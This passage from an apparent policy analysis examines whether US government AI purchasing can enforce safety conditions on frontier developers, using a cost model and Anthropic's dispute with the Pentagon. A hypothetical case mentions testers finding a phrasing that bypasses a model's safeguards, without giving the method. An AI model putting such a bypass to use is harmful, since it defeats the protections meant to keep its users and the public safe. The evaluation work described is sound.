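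The August plan would penalize failure much more heavily, but it does not mention federal contracts as a means of enforcement. Government examiners would check each developer's safety framework against federal minimum standards, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Developers that fell short would face statutory penalties. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model for 72 hours, or for longer if they went to court.

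The two documents are consistent if contracts were always meant as a stopgap. In May, Carson presented the contract condition as something the administration could enforce immediately, alongside compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. He urged Trump to work with Congress on a statute because the next administration could easily reverse an order. So the group with the most developed proposal for a contract condition did not think the condition could replace a law.

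The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, does not rely on purchasing either, at least in Sexton's account. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. It would license private auditors, whom the developers would pay. An auditor that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill would not require anyone to decide before release whether a model should reach the public. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one lawmaker was pushing in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models.

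### Incident reports and stolen weights

Testing a model before release cannot help if someone gets hold of it first. In April 2026 unauthorised users gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Carson used the case to argue for requiring incident reports, including reports of near misses, whether or not a model is on sale. He described these reports as a companion to testing and did not list them among the conditions for a contract. OpenAI's version of incident reporting covers incidents with deployed models and unauthorised access to sensitive weights.

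Carson's letter contains no requirement to protect model weights, although he had just cited a security failure. Congress had already acted on that point in Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, then write it into its contract rules and into CMMC. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the framework would bind contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Americans for Responsible Innovation said in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it had lobbied for the provision and expected it to give vendors a market incentive to guard against threats such as model theft.

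Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA is the closest federal law comes to a developer-level safety condition on AI contracts, but two features limit it. Its stated purpose, as quoted in Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*, is to "mitigate risks to the Department of Defense" from using the technology. The Pentagon could satisfy that by protecting the copy of a model on its own servers, leaving the developer's master copy as exposed as before. The department must also weigh the costs of each requirement against its benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). Contractors could use that to argue for fewer or weaker requirements.

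The state of CMMC also limits the new framework, which was supposed to enter contracts through that programme. After the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase in July 2026, a memorandum from the Department of War (2026) allowed buying offices to ask for self-assessments. An AI security rule added to contracts through CMMC today would therefore rely largely on companies assessing themselves.

The same act sets a clearer minimum standard by banning certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. Congress found it easier to exclude suppliers by nationality than by safety record. Section 1533 comes closer to requiring testing, since it sets up a team to write a standard assessment for the models the Pentagon uses. But that duty falls on the department, and it will affect vendors only if the Pentagon uses the assessment when choosing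 between them.

An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026), apparently for the fiscal 2027 act, would add strategies for protecting the weights of advanced systems to a list of planning tasks. Contractors' duties would not change until someone turned the resulting plan into a contract clause.

### One model under the May proposal

A hypothetical developer has spent $300 million on training in the past year and wants to sell its newly finished model to the public and the Department of Energy. This spending is well over Carson's threshold, so the developer sends the model to CAISI before launch.

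The testers try the model without its safeguards and find that it can break into poorly defended networks. With the safeguards on, it refuses almost every such request, but after a week the testers find a phrasing that gets around the safeguards. They withhold approval and ask for a fix.

The developer can repair the safeguard and retake the test, or launch at once and give up the federal sale. Suppose that each month of delay costs it $100 million in lost commercial sales and that its federal business is worth $60 million a year. On those invented figures, a delay of more than about 18 days costs more than a year of federal sales, so waiting pays only if the repair and second test take less time than that. Until Congress acted, nothing in Carson's scheme would stop the launch, although the Commerce Department might step in with export controls, as it did with Fable.

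If the developer delays launch for a ten-day repair and CAISI then approves the release, everyone who buys the product gets the improved safeguard. The condition protects the public because Carson ties the contract to approval for release rather than approval for government use. If it required approval only for government use, the developer could launch immediately, repair the government's version later and keep both public and government customers. Accepting tests completed after launch would have much the same effect.

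The contracting officer at the Department of Energy now needs only proof of the greenlight. The developer certifies that the model it is delivering is the one CAISI tested, and risks a False Claims Act suit if it lies. But developers revise their models often, and Carson did not say how large a change would require a new test. Without clear thresholds, the greenlight could soon apply only to an outdated version of the model. OpenAI's plan does call for clear thresholds for re-evaluation.

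### What a contract could add to state law

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that already require developers to publish safety frameworks, so a federal contract that required only a published framework would repeat what large developers must already do. OpenAI considers the three laws similar enough to form the basis of a federal law. It draws on them for a list of duties it wants Congress to adopt, including evaluating severe risks, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and securing unreleased weights.

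State law does not require the greenlight Carson proposes. In August his group wrote that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own commitments over the previous two years. A company can comply with a duty to publish a safety framework by publishing a weak one, but a buyer can insist on a particular standard, have the government test the product against it before release, and refuse to buy it if it falls short.

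Contracts would also give a developer's employees a possible financial reward for exposing false safety claims. State law may protect workers who report a safety failure, but under the False Claims Act, workers can be paid if they prove that the company lied to a federal customer.

The state laws have wider coverage than contract conditions because they bind large developers whether or not they want government business, but Congress could override them. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety once a federal framework is in place, while Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow this only narrowly and only if the federal rules were strong. If Congress replaced the state laws with weaker rules, contracts would be one of the few remaining ways to impose stricter duties.

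## The case that buying power is weak or serves other goals

A contract condition works only if the developer would rather meet it than lose the sale, and some sceptics doubt that developers would. Frontier developers earn most of their money from private customers, so they can refuse a condition, bargain it down, or meet it in a version that only the government uses. Other sceptics accept that the pressure may work but worry about how governments will use it. A government can put almost any demand in a contract, the public may never read the terms, and the next administration can demand the opposite.

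### Why vendors may have the upper hand

Tillipman (2026), who expects government purchasing to be effective, still raised a doubt about it in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*. Tillipman wrote that federal contracts are "only a small fraction" of leading AI companies' commercial revenue, and that it was an open question whether those companies would accept GSA's March draft. By June, Tillipman was stressing that contractors rarely walk away. These points are compatible, because a vendor that intends to stay still has good reason to bargain.

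GSA's federal AI clause shows how well industry can bargain. The March draft gave the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose and barred systems from refusing a request on the basis of the vendor's own policies. Both terms had gone by June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed a narrower licence and asked for more cuts. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also still had objections in August. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the version that took effect on 19 October included changes industry groups had requested.

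This is good evidence that vendors can change purchasing terms, but not that their lobbying harms safety, because in this case it protected their safeguards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had objected that the ban on refusals would make companies disable their guardrails at the government's request.

Vendors also tend to know more than the people buying from them. In *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges*, Bristol law professor Sanchez-Graells (2024) considers a requirement that a tool be accurate. A legislator cannot sensibly set one figure, such as 90%, for every use, because accuracy can conflict with fairness or explainability and because errors do more damage in some settings than in others. The buyer has to choose a level for each tool, then settle how to measure accuracy, over what period, how many faulty answers in a row are tolerable,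 and what the vendor must do about them. These negotiations can continue for as long as the agency uses the tool. Sanchez-Graells argues that a large technology company can steer them, and that it often assesses its own compliance afterwards.

Even a well-drafted contract term may go unenforced. The staff responsible for enforcing it are usually the ones who work with the tool, and they may waive an accuracy requirement to meet their own targets. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, called Britain's reliance on contracts a "regulatory hallucination", meaning a plausible but wrong answer that policymakers give with great confidence. He argues that this approach presumes the public buyer is stronger than the vendor and makes the rules, and that both presumptions often fail for AI.

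He was writing mainly about harm from public bodies' own use of AI, so his argument applies only partly to dangerous-capability tests. A local council cannot judge a vendor's evaluation, but CAISI has run many evaluations itself. With both kinds of test, there is a risk that staff will waive a condition, because an office that depends on a model will not want to lose it over a late report.

Flowdown clauses are supposed to carry conditions up to the developer, but they can leave small contractors liable for conduct they cannot see. Under the March draft, a small firm selling a document tool built on Claude would have had to make sure that Anthropic complied with GSA's clause. The firm could face a False Claims Act suit if Anthropic did not comply, while Anthropic would not be bound by the contract. Tillipman calls this a "David and Goliath problem". CGP (2026), a coalition of companies that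 sell to the government, raised a similar objection to the June draft. It said most contractors only integrate or use language models, and cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its provider from having people review content. Tillipman also expects large companies to absorb or negotiate around GSA's terms more easily than smaller ones. If she is right, a safety condition could place the greatest burden on the firms with the least influence over the model.

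### A model of the vendor's choice

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, studied whether EU rules would change the AI products that companies sell elsewhere. A company facing a strict rule in one market first decides whether to stay in that market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell one compliant product everywhere or keep two versions. A vendor faces the same decisions when a government buys on special terms.

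The model below is this reference's own simplification of their framework. It has four quantities:

- **G** is the developer's profit from government sales, before the cost of the condition.
- **C** is the cost of meeting the condition in everything the developer sells.
- **S** is the cost of meeting it only in a separate government product.
- **B** is the extra profit from private customers who value what the condition requires. It is negative if they dislike it.

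Complying everywhere yields G + B − C. A separate product yields G − S. Leaving the government market yields 0. Suppose that G is 100, C is 60 and S is 30, in millions of dollars a year. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on B:

| B | Comply everywhere | Separate product | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 70 | 0 | Separate product |
| 20 | 60 | 70 | 0 | Separate product |
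| 40 | 80 | 70 | 0 | Comply everywhere |
| 70 | 110 | 70 | 0 | Comply everywhere |

Complying everywhere yields more than a separate product only if B is more than 30. In general, it yields more when G + B − C > G − S. G cancels, leaving B > C − S. Suppose the government becomes a customer ten times as large, so that G is 1,000, and B is 20. Complying everywhere then yields 960 and a separate product yields 970, so the developer still builds two versions.

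G does determine whether the developer stays. If G falls to 20 and B is still 20, the developer loses 20 by complying everywhere and 10 by making a separate product, so it leaves. The size of the government's budget therefore affects whether the government can get a safe product for itself. Whether other customers get one too depends on the cost of separation and on what they will pay for.

When B is 70, the developer would adopt the practice without a government contract, since B exceeds C. So in this example the purchase causes the practice to spread only when B is between 30 and 60. The cheaper it is to build a separate version, the narrower that range. With S at 5, B would have to be between 55 and 60. Purchasing can therefore easily get too much credit, because a practice that spreads after a government asks for it may be one that private customers were about to pay for anyway.

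C and S both include the cost of work that the developer does only once, such as designing a test. Suppose this work costs 20, extending the practice to private customers costs another 40, and maintaining two versions costs 10. C is then 60 and S is 30, as before. The developer's choice depends only on the 40 and the 10, because it pays the 20 whether it sells one version or two.

The cost of maintaining two versions of a product depends on how early in development they diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for a change to the foundations of a system, such as its training data, which may require training a second model. Later changes cost much less. When Europe revised its driver-assistance rules in 2018, Tesla complied through a software update that reduced Autopilot's functions there, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A setting that controls what an agency's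 chatbot refuses to answer is closer to the Tesla update than to a second training run.

One dangerous-capability test can serve every customer, so the biggest drawback of extending that practice may be that it delays the private launch, as under Carson's proposal.

B is the weakest point in the sceptics' case, because the government can change it. Customers often cannot judge a product's safety even after using it, and Siegmann and Anderljung note that buyers may treat compliance with a strict rule as a sign of quality. If a bank starts asking whether CAISI has tested a model, B rises, and the developer has more reason to sell the tested version to everyone. Tillipman's argument that evaluation serves as a credential is in effect a claim that B will rise this way. But B can also fall below zero, for instance if private customers find the government's version too cautious.

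The model leaves out competition, which also matters. A developer that complies alone may lose customers to one that does not. Siegmann and Anderljung expect companies in a concentrated market to converge more easily on selling one compliant product, since none is then at a disadvantage. Very few companies train frontier models, so compliance is somewhat more likely to spread.

### Conditions that a developer cannot separate

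Some developer-level conditions, such as protecting the master copy of a model's weights, can't be met for a government version alone. A developer could limit them to government work only by training a different model for the government and keeping it separate, which would make S very large.

The developer must then either comply everywhere or leave. It stays if G is greater than C − B, so with C at 60 and B at 10, G must be more than 50. A government worth 100 to the developer gets better security for everyone, but one worth 40 gets nothing because the developer leaves. The sceptics' point about revenue applies fully here, so it matters how much developers earn from governments.

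The same arithmetic limits how much a government can ask for. With G at 100 and B at 10, a developer will accept a condition that costs up to 110. Other conditions count against the same limit. Suppose terms on data ownership and American suppliers already cost the developer 70, net of any benefit. Adding a security requirement with a net cost of 50 would bring the total to 120, and the developer would do better to leave. An administration could therefore crowd out a safety condition without opposing it.

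A government can also penalize a developer for refusing its terms. In the model, a developer that refuses loses only its government sales. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with more than that when it designated the company a supply chain risk for refusing to drop limits on military use. If refusing costs an extra 50, a developer with G at 100 will accept a net cost of up to 150. The threat doesn't affect whether the developer makes one product or two, because it avoids the penalty either way. The threat affects the public only when the developer cannot separate the versions.

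The wording of a security requirement matters a lot, because a vendor that fails to get the requirement deleted can get most of what it wants by having it narrowed to cover only the copy of the model on government servers instead of every copy.

### Rules that only the parties can see

In a March 2026 article on regulation by contract, Tillipman argued that the government was using contracts to settle questions that belong to Congress and the courts. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and reached a deal with OpenAI.

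Contracts bind only the parties that sign them. This is a serious gap for safety, because a careless developer can avoid a contract's safety conditions by staying out of federal work or by selling to private customers who don't ask for the same evidence of safety.

The negotiations also happen out of public view. OpenAI used "agreement", "contract" and "deal" interchangeably and did not identify the legal form of its arrangement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then posted amended terms on social media after a backlash from users and industry employees. Tillipman writes that without the full text, outsiders could not tell whether the limits were enforceable.

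Tillipman's remaining objection is that the government interprets the terms. Under the ordinary rules, a contractor that thinks an agency has broken a term must usually keep working and seek money afterwards. A vendor may have the right to end the agreement, but by the time it does so, the conduct it objected to has happened. In practice, she argues, a vendor's limits hold only to the extent that it can keep technical controls in place.

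Most of this concerns limits that a vendor places on the government. With safety conditions, the government places limits on the vendor, and an agency has stronger tools to enforce them because it can terminate the contract or decline to renew it. Tillipman later described contracts as highly effective at conscripting suppliers. Her March argument is therefore weak evidence that safety conditions will fail.

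The argument is much stronger as a warning about who can defend safety terms in a contract. Suppose an agency depends on a model and the model's developer finds a required test expensive. Both would gain by dropping the test. The people it protects, including everyone who uses the same model outside government, have no part in the negotiation and may never learn that the test was required. If Congress had written the test into law, the agency could not simply waive it.

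Conditions set by executive order are also easy to reverse. Sixteen months after Trump rescinded Biden's AI order, which had required frontier developers to share safety test results, his administration was reportedly considering a review of models before release. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) called this plan arguably more intrusive than Biden's order. A developer that expects a condition to last two years has little reason to rebuild its business around it. Making a temporary version for the government will look cheaper, even if a permanent condition would have justified a single standard.

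### When the condition is an opinion

Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, worries mainly about what a safety condition can lead to, and he cites China as an example. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it extended registration to public generative AI services and added security assessments. According to Loesel, the requirement was light at first, but regulators came to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and reflected "core socialist values".

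He imagines the same drift in Washington. The government might first ask a developer to show that its model will not help users build a cyberweapon. A later administration, with the same power to delay a release, might ask the developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

Loesel was arguing against compulsory review before release, which is only partly analogous to purchasing. A Chinese company that fails the review cannot offer its product to the public, whereas an American company that loses a federal contract can still sell to everyone else. Loesel proposes voluntary testing by CAISI instead. But Tillipman argued in June that purchasing can turn voluntary testing into a requirement without any new law. If she is right, Loesel's alternative could lead back to the problem he wants to avoid.

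In July 2025, the United States made the content of language models a condition of federal purchases. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) told agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most destructive ideologies that can distort a model's output. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage that explains why the order uses purchasing rather than regulation. The passage says officials should be slow to regulate the models that private customers use, but have a duty not to buy models that put ideology ahead of accuracy. Trump nonetheless hoped the order would have an effect beyond federal purchases, saying, "I encourage all American companies to join us."

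EFF called Trump's order on "woke" AI in government an attempt to strong-arm companies into fitting their models to the administration's ideology. Secreto, a former Commerce Department official quoted in WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, compared the order with China's approach and called federal contracts a "softer but still coercive route" that pushes companies to censor themselves. The order relies on companies to disclose some of the internal policies that guide their chatbots, rather than requiring Chinese-style filters.

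GSA's March draft went further by reserving a right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" using undisclosed methods. It required only commercially reasonable efforts from vendors, but Tillipman still saw it as a political requirement presented as a demand for better output. Vendors cannot prepare for a secret test of neutrality, and because the buyer also judges the results, they have no neutral party to appeal to.

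If government purchasing can spread safety practices, it can spread these political conditions too. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) argues, as supporters of safety conditions do, that the government buys so much that its rules for language models could affect the whole industry. Critics who consider the government too small a customer to improve developers' safety practices should not worry much that it will dictate developers' politics.

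Both worries can be true if some contract conditions cost developers much more to meet than others. A neutrality rule may need only new instructions for the government's chatbot, so a developer will probably accept it even for a small contract. The vendor's decision model suggests that the developer would then limit the change to the government's version. But a developer that wants to please officials, a motive the model leaves out, might make the same cheap change for everyone. Securing model weights costs far more and wins less political favour. The government may therefore have enough leverage to influence models' outputs but not developers' security.

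### What would count as evidence

If a frontier developer gave up a large contract rather than accept a safety condition, that would support the view that government money is too small to matter. The view would be much weaker if developers accepted expensive conditions in return for modest sales, and could not limit those conditions to the products they sell to government. Public praise for a condition is poor evidence either way, because a company can praise a condition without changing its practices.

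Evidence that a government purchasing condition spread to commercial products should show that the practice appeared in them after the condition, at companies that had resisted it, and without a state law or private customers' demands that would explain it equally well. Differences between government and commercial versions in data handling or refusals would be unsurprising, but differences in testing or security would seriously weaken the case for spillover.

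Tillipman's and Loesel's objections depend more on how governments behave. Both gain support if agencies use contracts to remove safeguards, or if safety terms disappear when a new president takes office. A published safety condition that outlasted an administration would count against both objections, especially if officials enforced it against a developer they liked.

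## How large a customer the government is for AI developers

In the decision model, the size of the government's business determines whether a developer stays in the government market. Anthropic had to estimate the value of that business in March 2026, when it asked a federal court to block the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation and needed to show what the designation would cost. It published its accounts in October, when it filed to go public. Together, these figures show roughly how much governments are worth to one of the largest frontier developers.

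### Government's share of revenue

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court that the company had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue (what customers would pay over a full year on their current terms) from the public sector in 2026. He also expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million a year in existing and anticipated Pentagon contracts, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. The $500 million figure seems to include sales through contractors, because Ramasamy said it could shrink or disappear if defence contractors cut ties.

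Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that the government's share of it depends heavily on the date. AI companies usually quote a run rate, typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In statements collected by Willison (2026), Anthropic put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in early April 2026 and $47 billion in May. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private research firm, estimates $80 billion at the end of October.

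| Government business, per year | Share of $9 billion (end of 2025) | Share of $30 billion (April 2026) | Share of $80 billion (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement, at its ceiling: $100 million | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Expected Pentagon revenue: $150 million | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Expected public-sector revenue: $500 million | 5.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The first column is closest to what Anthropic's managers knew in February, when they refused the Pentagon's terms. The last column is probably too low for the public sector as a whole, because it compares a March forecast with October sales. Ramasamy said that recurring revenue from public-sector customers had quadrupled between December and January, and without the dispute it might have kept up with the rest of the business. Even so, an estimate much above 6% is hard to justify.

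Anthropic earns far more from other customers. According to Sacra's account of the filing, its five largest accounts brought in about a quarter of its $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They averaged $1.7 billion each, about three times what Anthropic had expected from the entire public sector in a year. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue over the same period came from customers breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. It therefore has more money at stake in enforcing its own rules than it had in government sales.

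For the other developers that signed Pentagon agreements in 2025, only the contract ceiling can be compared with revenue. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and was worth up to $200 million, or at most $100 million a year, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An agreement of the same size and length would be worth at most about 0.2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which the Wall Street Journal put at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. For Google, the share would be about 0.03% of the roughly $350 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, had in 2024. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, it would be 5%, which gives a newcomer such as xAI more reason to accept a condition.

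### Ceilings, obligations and total federal spending

Headlines about government AI contracts usually give the ceiling, which is the most the government can spend under the contract. The obligation, the amount it has legally committed to pay, is a better measure of its spending. Ramasamy's figures are neither ceilings nor obligations, since they include contracts that Anthropic only expected to win. That may explain why he projected $150 million a year from the Pentagon when Anthropic's best-known agreement with it allowed no more than $100 million.

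Schoemaker's figure for AI awards across all federal agencies in 2022 is $3.3 billion, about 0.4% of yearly contract spending. Tillipman describes the government as the largest buyer, which is true of contracts in general, but AI purchases were a small part of that spending.

The 2022 figure of $3.3 billion covers AI of every kind and predates the sale of chatbots to agencies. If agencies spent that much today on frontier models alone, and all of it went to Anthropic and OpenAI, it would make up about 2.5% of the two companies' combined revenue run rate of $130 billion. Federal spending would have to be four times as large, and still go only to those two companies, to reach a tenth of their sales.

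### The one-dollar offers

In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give government agencies access to their AI tools for $1 each. A company that charges so little is not seeking revenue from the sale, and probably loses money on every heavy user. The case for purchasing power depends first on developers wanting federal customers, and the offers are good evidence that they did and that they were competing for them.

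It is less clear what the companies hoped to gain. Ramasamy told the court that Anthropic expected its public-sector business to grow to multiple billions of dollars over five years, so the discount may have been an ordinary investment in later sales. In *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, Edwards (2025) argued that the deal was about power rather than price. He or she expected agencies to adopt the tools faster and more widely, come to rely on two companies, and be left in a weak position if something went wrong.

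Her warning fits the Pentagon better than the civilian agencies. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026, GSA immediately suspended Claude on its USAi platform. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The $1 offers had not locked these agencies in. The Pentagon moved more slowly. In mid-June, more than three months after the order, it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026) and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider".

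A $1 price also makes a contract less effective for enforcing safety conditions, because withholding a dollar puts little pressure on a vendor. Damages under the False Claims Act depend on the government's loss, so for a nearly free product they could be trivial unless the government proved some other loss. The government could still seek penalties for each false claim and threaten to cancel the contract. But when the price is this low, an agency's leverage depends on what the vendor hopes to earn later.

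### Leverage that does not show up in revenue

One argument that revenue understates the government's leverage is that only a government can grant or withdraw access to classified work. Anthropic spent 18 months being vetted for a Top Secret facility clearance and built separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security users. A developer that stops working with the government loses the benefit of that investment.

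But the same arrangement gave Anthropic leverage over the Pentagon. Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026) described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and threatened either to exclude the company as a security risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. A buyer with an equally good substitute has little need to compel a seller. The Pentagon's leverage over developers has grown since then because it now has more suppliers for the same work.

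Contractors are probably the most important of these channels. In a declaration quoted in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated how much the government's actions could cost the company. If customers stopped using Claude only in their work for the Pentagon, hundreds of millions of dollars of Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be at risk. If many of them decided that any dealings with Anthropic endangered their government contracts, the loss could reach billions. He estimated that defence contractors and other companies financially dependent on the Pentagon might cut their spending on Claude by 50–100%.

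"Multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, about 13 times the $150 million that Ramasamy expected to lose directly. This is the best evidence that the government's influence can far exceed its purchases. That influence also depends on how widely the government's demand extends. Rao's lower estimate corresponds to a rule about the AI used in Pentagon work, as in an ordinary flowdown clause. The higher estimate requires contractors to be afraid of doing any business with the developer.

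How much a government contract helps a developer win private customers is harder to establish. After the designation, over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being linked to it. Its chief commercial officer described their reaction as "deep fear, confusion and doubt", according to Republic World. But the president had just attacked the company by name, and the reaction does not show that these customers had bought Claude because the government used it. An agency that quietly chose another vendor for safety reasons would probably cause much less alarm, and the effect on private buyers might even be useful if they learned why.

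The government can also restrict a company's business beyond its own purchases. Whitford (2026), in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*, described federal contracts as the administration's "mechanism of influence" over developers in May. The export restrictions of June went further than any cancelled contract could have, because Anthropic disabled two models for every customer to ensure compliance, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported. Developers who negotiate with an agency know that the same government holds these other powers. When Anthropic asked a government lawyer in March to commit to no further retaliation before the next hearing, he declined, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

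Courts have not settled how far a government may lawfully go. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" but that the broader measures against Anthropic were illegal retaliation. A divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court for a rehearing. If the California ruling prevails, a developer that refuses a condition should normally lose only its government business.

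### What happened to Anthropic's sales

Anthropic's executives gave the court several examples of private business that the dispute had damaged:

- A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which ended an expected pipeline of more than $100 million.
- Talks with financial institutions, together worth about $180 million, ran into trouble.
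- Another customer paused a $15 million contract.
- A financial technology company cut a planned $10 million contract to $5 million and cited the Pentagon situation.

These add up to about $300 million. Some of it was business Anthropic only hoped to win. The executives were also trying to persuade a judge that the harm was serious, so they had a strong incentive to choose their worst examples.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the dispute began. According to Sacra, the company took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which included the first month of the dispute, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The $6.8 billion increase between the first two quarters was more than 20 times the value of the damaged deals. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, puts growth in the first half of the year at 1,300%.

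Rao had also feared for Anthropic's ability to raise money, on which the company depended. By March it had raised more than $60 billion from investors and earned only about $5 billion in revenue since it began selling. But investors' valuation of the company rose from $380 billion two weeks before the president's order to $965 billion in late May, while the designation was still in court.

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when it made an operating loss of $567 million. Both have more obvious causes than the dispute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to the practical quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals', and mentions that customers disliked several releases. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to the cost of renting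 computing power at short notice.

Losing the government as a customer may still have cost Anthropic money. The court blocked the president's order and the Pentagon's measures on 26 March, four weeks after the order, so defence contractors were not under the full ban for long. Rao's prediction that they might cut their spending by 50–100% was therefore never properly tested. Demand for AI was also growing so quickly that even a $2 billion loss would be hard to detect, because Anthropic could have doubled its sales despite it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in October that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts because of the dispute. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, so this is weak evidence of actual losses.

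The figures do show that a frontier developer can fall out with its largest government customer and keep growing very fast, and other developers have presumably noticed.

### The three outcomes with real figures

The model compares profits, but Anthropic doesn't report its profit on government business. Revenue is a generous upper limit on that profit, so G is at most $500 million if the whole public sector acts together and $100 million if the Pentagon acts alone through an agreement like the one it signed in 2025.

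Suppose the government sets a condition that Anthropic cannot meet for the government alone, such as better protection for the master copy of its model weights, and private customers do not care about it. Anthropic should accept the condition if it costs less than G, and otherwise stop selling to the government. The most it should spend is about 0.6% of its October run rate if every public-sector buyer insists on the condition, and about 0.1% if only the Pentagon does. Serious security against theft by a foreign government could easily cost more than that.

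Delaying a launch to meet a government condition could also cost a developer more than the government's business is worth. Suppose that a new model would add 5% to Anthropic's sales of $80 billion a year, or about $11 million a day, and that sales missed during a delay would be lost rather than postponed. A condition that delayed the launch by 30 days would cost about $330 million. That is more than the Pentagon's business would be worth to Anthropic, but the whole public sector's business might be worth the cost. If the model would add 10%, the delay would cost more than even the whole public sector's business is worth.

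A developer gets G whether it sells one version to everyone or makes a separate one for the government, so these figures don't make Anthropic more likely to extend a separable condition to all its customers. They only show that it can afford to make a government version. Claude Gov already existed when the dispute began, and the Pentagon was prepared to pay for it.

When a developer applies a safety practice to all its customers, private demand (B in the model) matters most, and at Anthropic's scale a small change in it outweighs everything the government spends with the company. If the practice attracted private customers worth 1% of the October run rate, that would add $800 million a year, more than the whole expected public-sector business. A government that wants to change what a developer does for everyone would therefore do better to persuade banks and hospitals to ask for the same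 practice than to increase its own budget. That makes published test results more valuable than a larger contract. A badly designed condition is also risky, because a practice that drove away 1% of private sales would cost the developer more than the government could make up.

The government's power to exclude a developer increases what the developer would lose by refusing its terms. If refusal would cost Anthropic the $500 million and another $2 billion in lost contractor sales, it should accept an inseparable condition with a net cost of up to $2.5 billion, or about 3% of its run rate. That could pay for a great deal of security work. But when Anthropic faced roughly this choice in February, it refused. Its managers may have expected to win in court, or thought that giving way would hurt the company more with staff and private customers. The company also told the court that dropping its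 limits would betray its founding purpose, an objection that more government spending would not easily overcome.

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove two limits on the use of its model, whereas a government using its purchases to promote safety would usually ask a developer to add limits. A company that gives up hundreds of millions of dollars to keep a safeguard would probably accept a testing requirement for much less. The threat of losing government business might work better on a developer with weaker principles and a greater need for the money, but that developer could also be persuaded to remove a safeguard.

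## When public purchasing requirements have spread to private markets

A government that accounts for a small share of a developer's sales could still change what the developer sells to everyone if its purchases altered what private customers want (B in the decision model) or what a practice costs (C). The model held both fixed. Economists and historians have studied several markets in which governments bought on special terms, from office buildings to encrypted telephones, and in some of these markets government purchases seem to have shifted private demand or costs.

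### Green buildings in California

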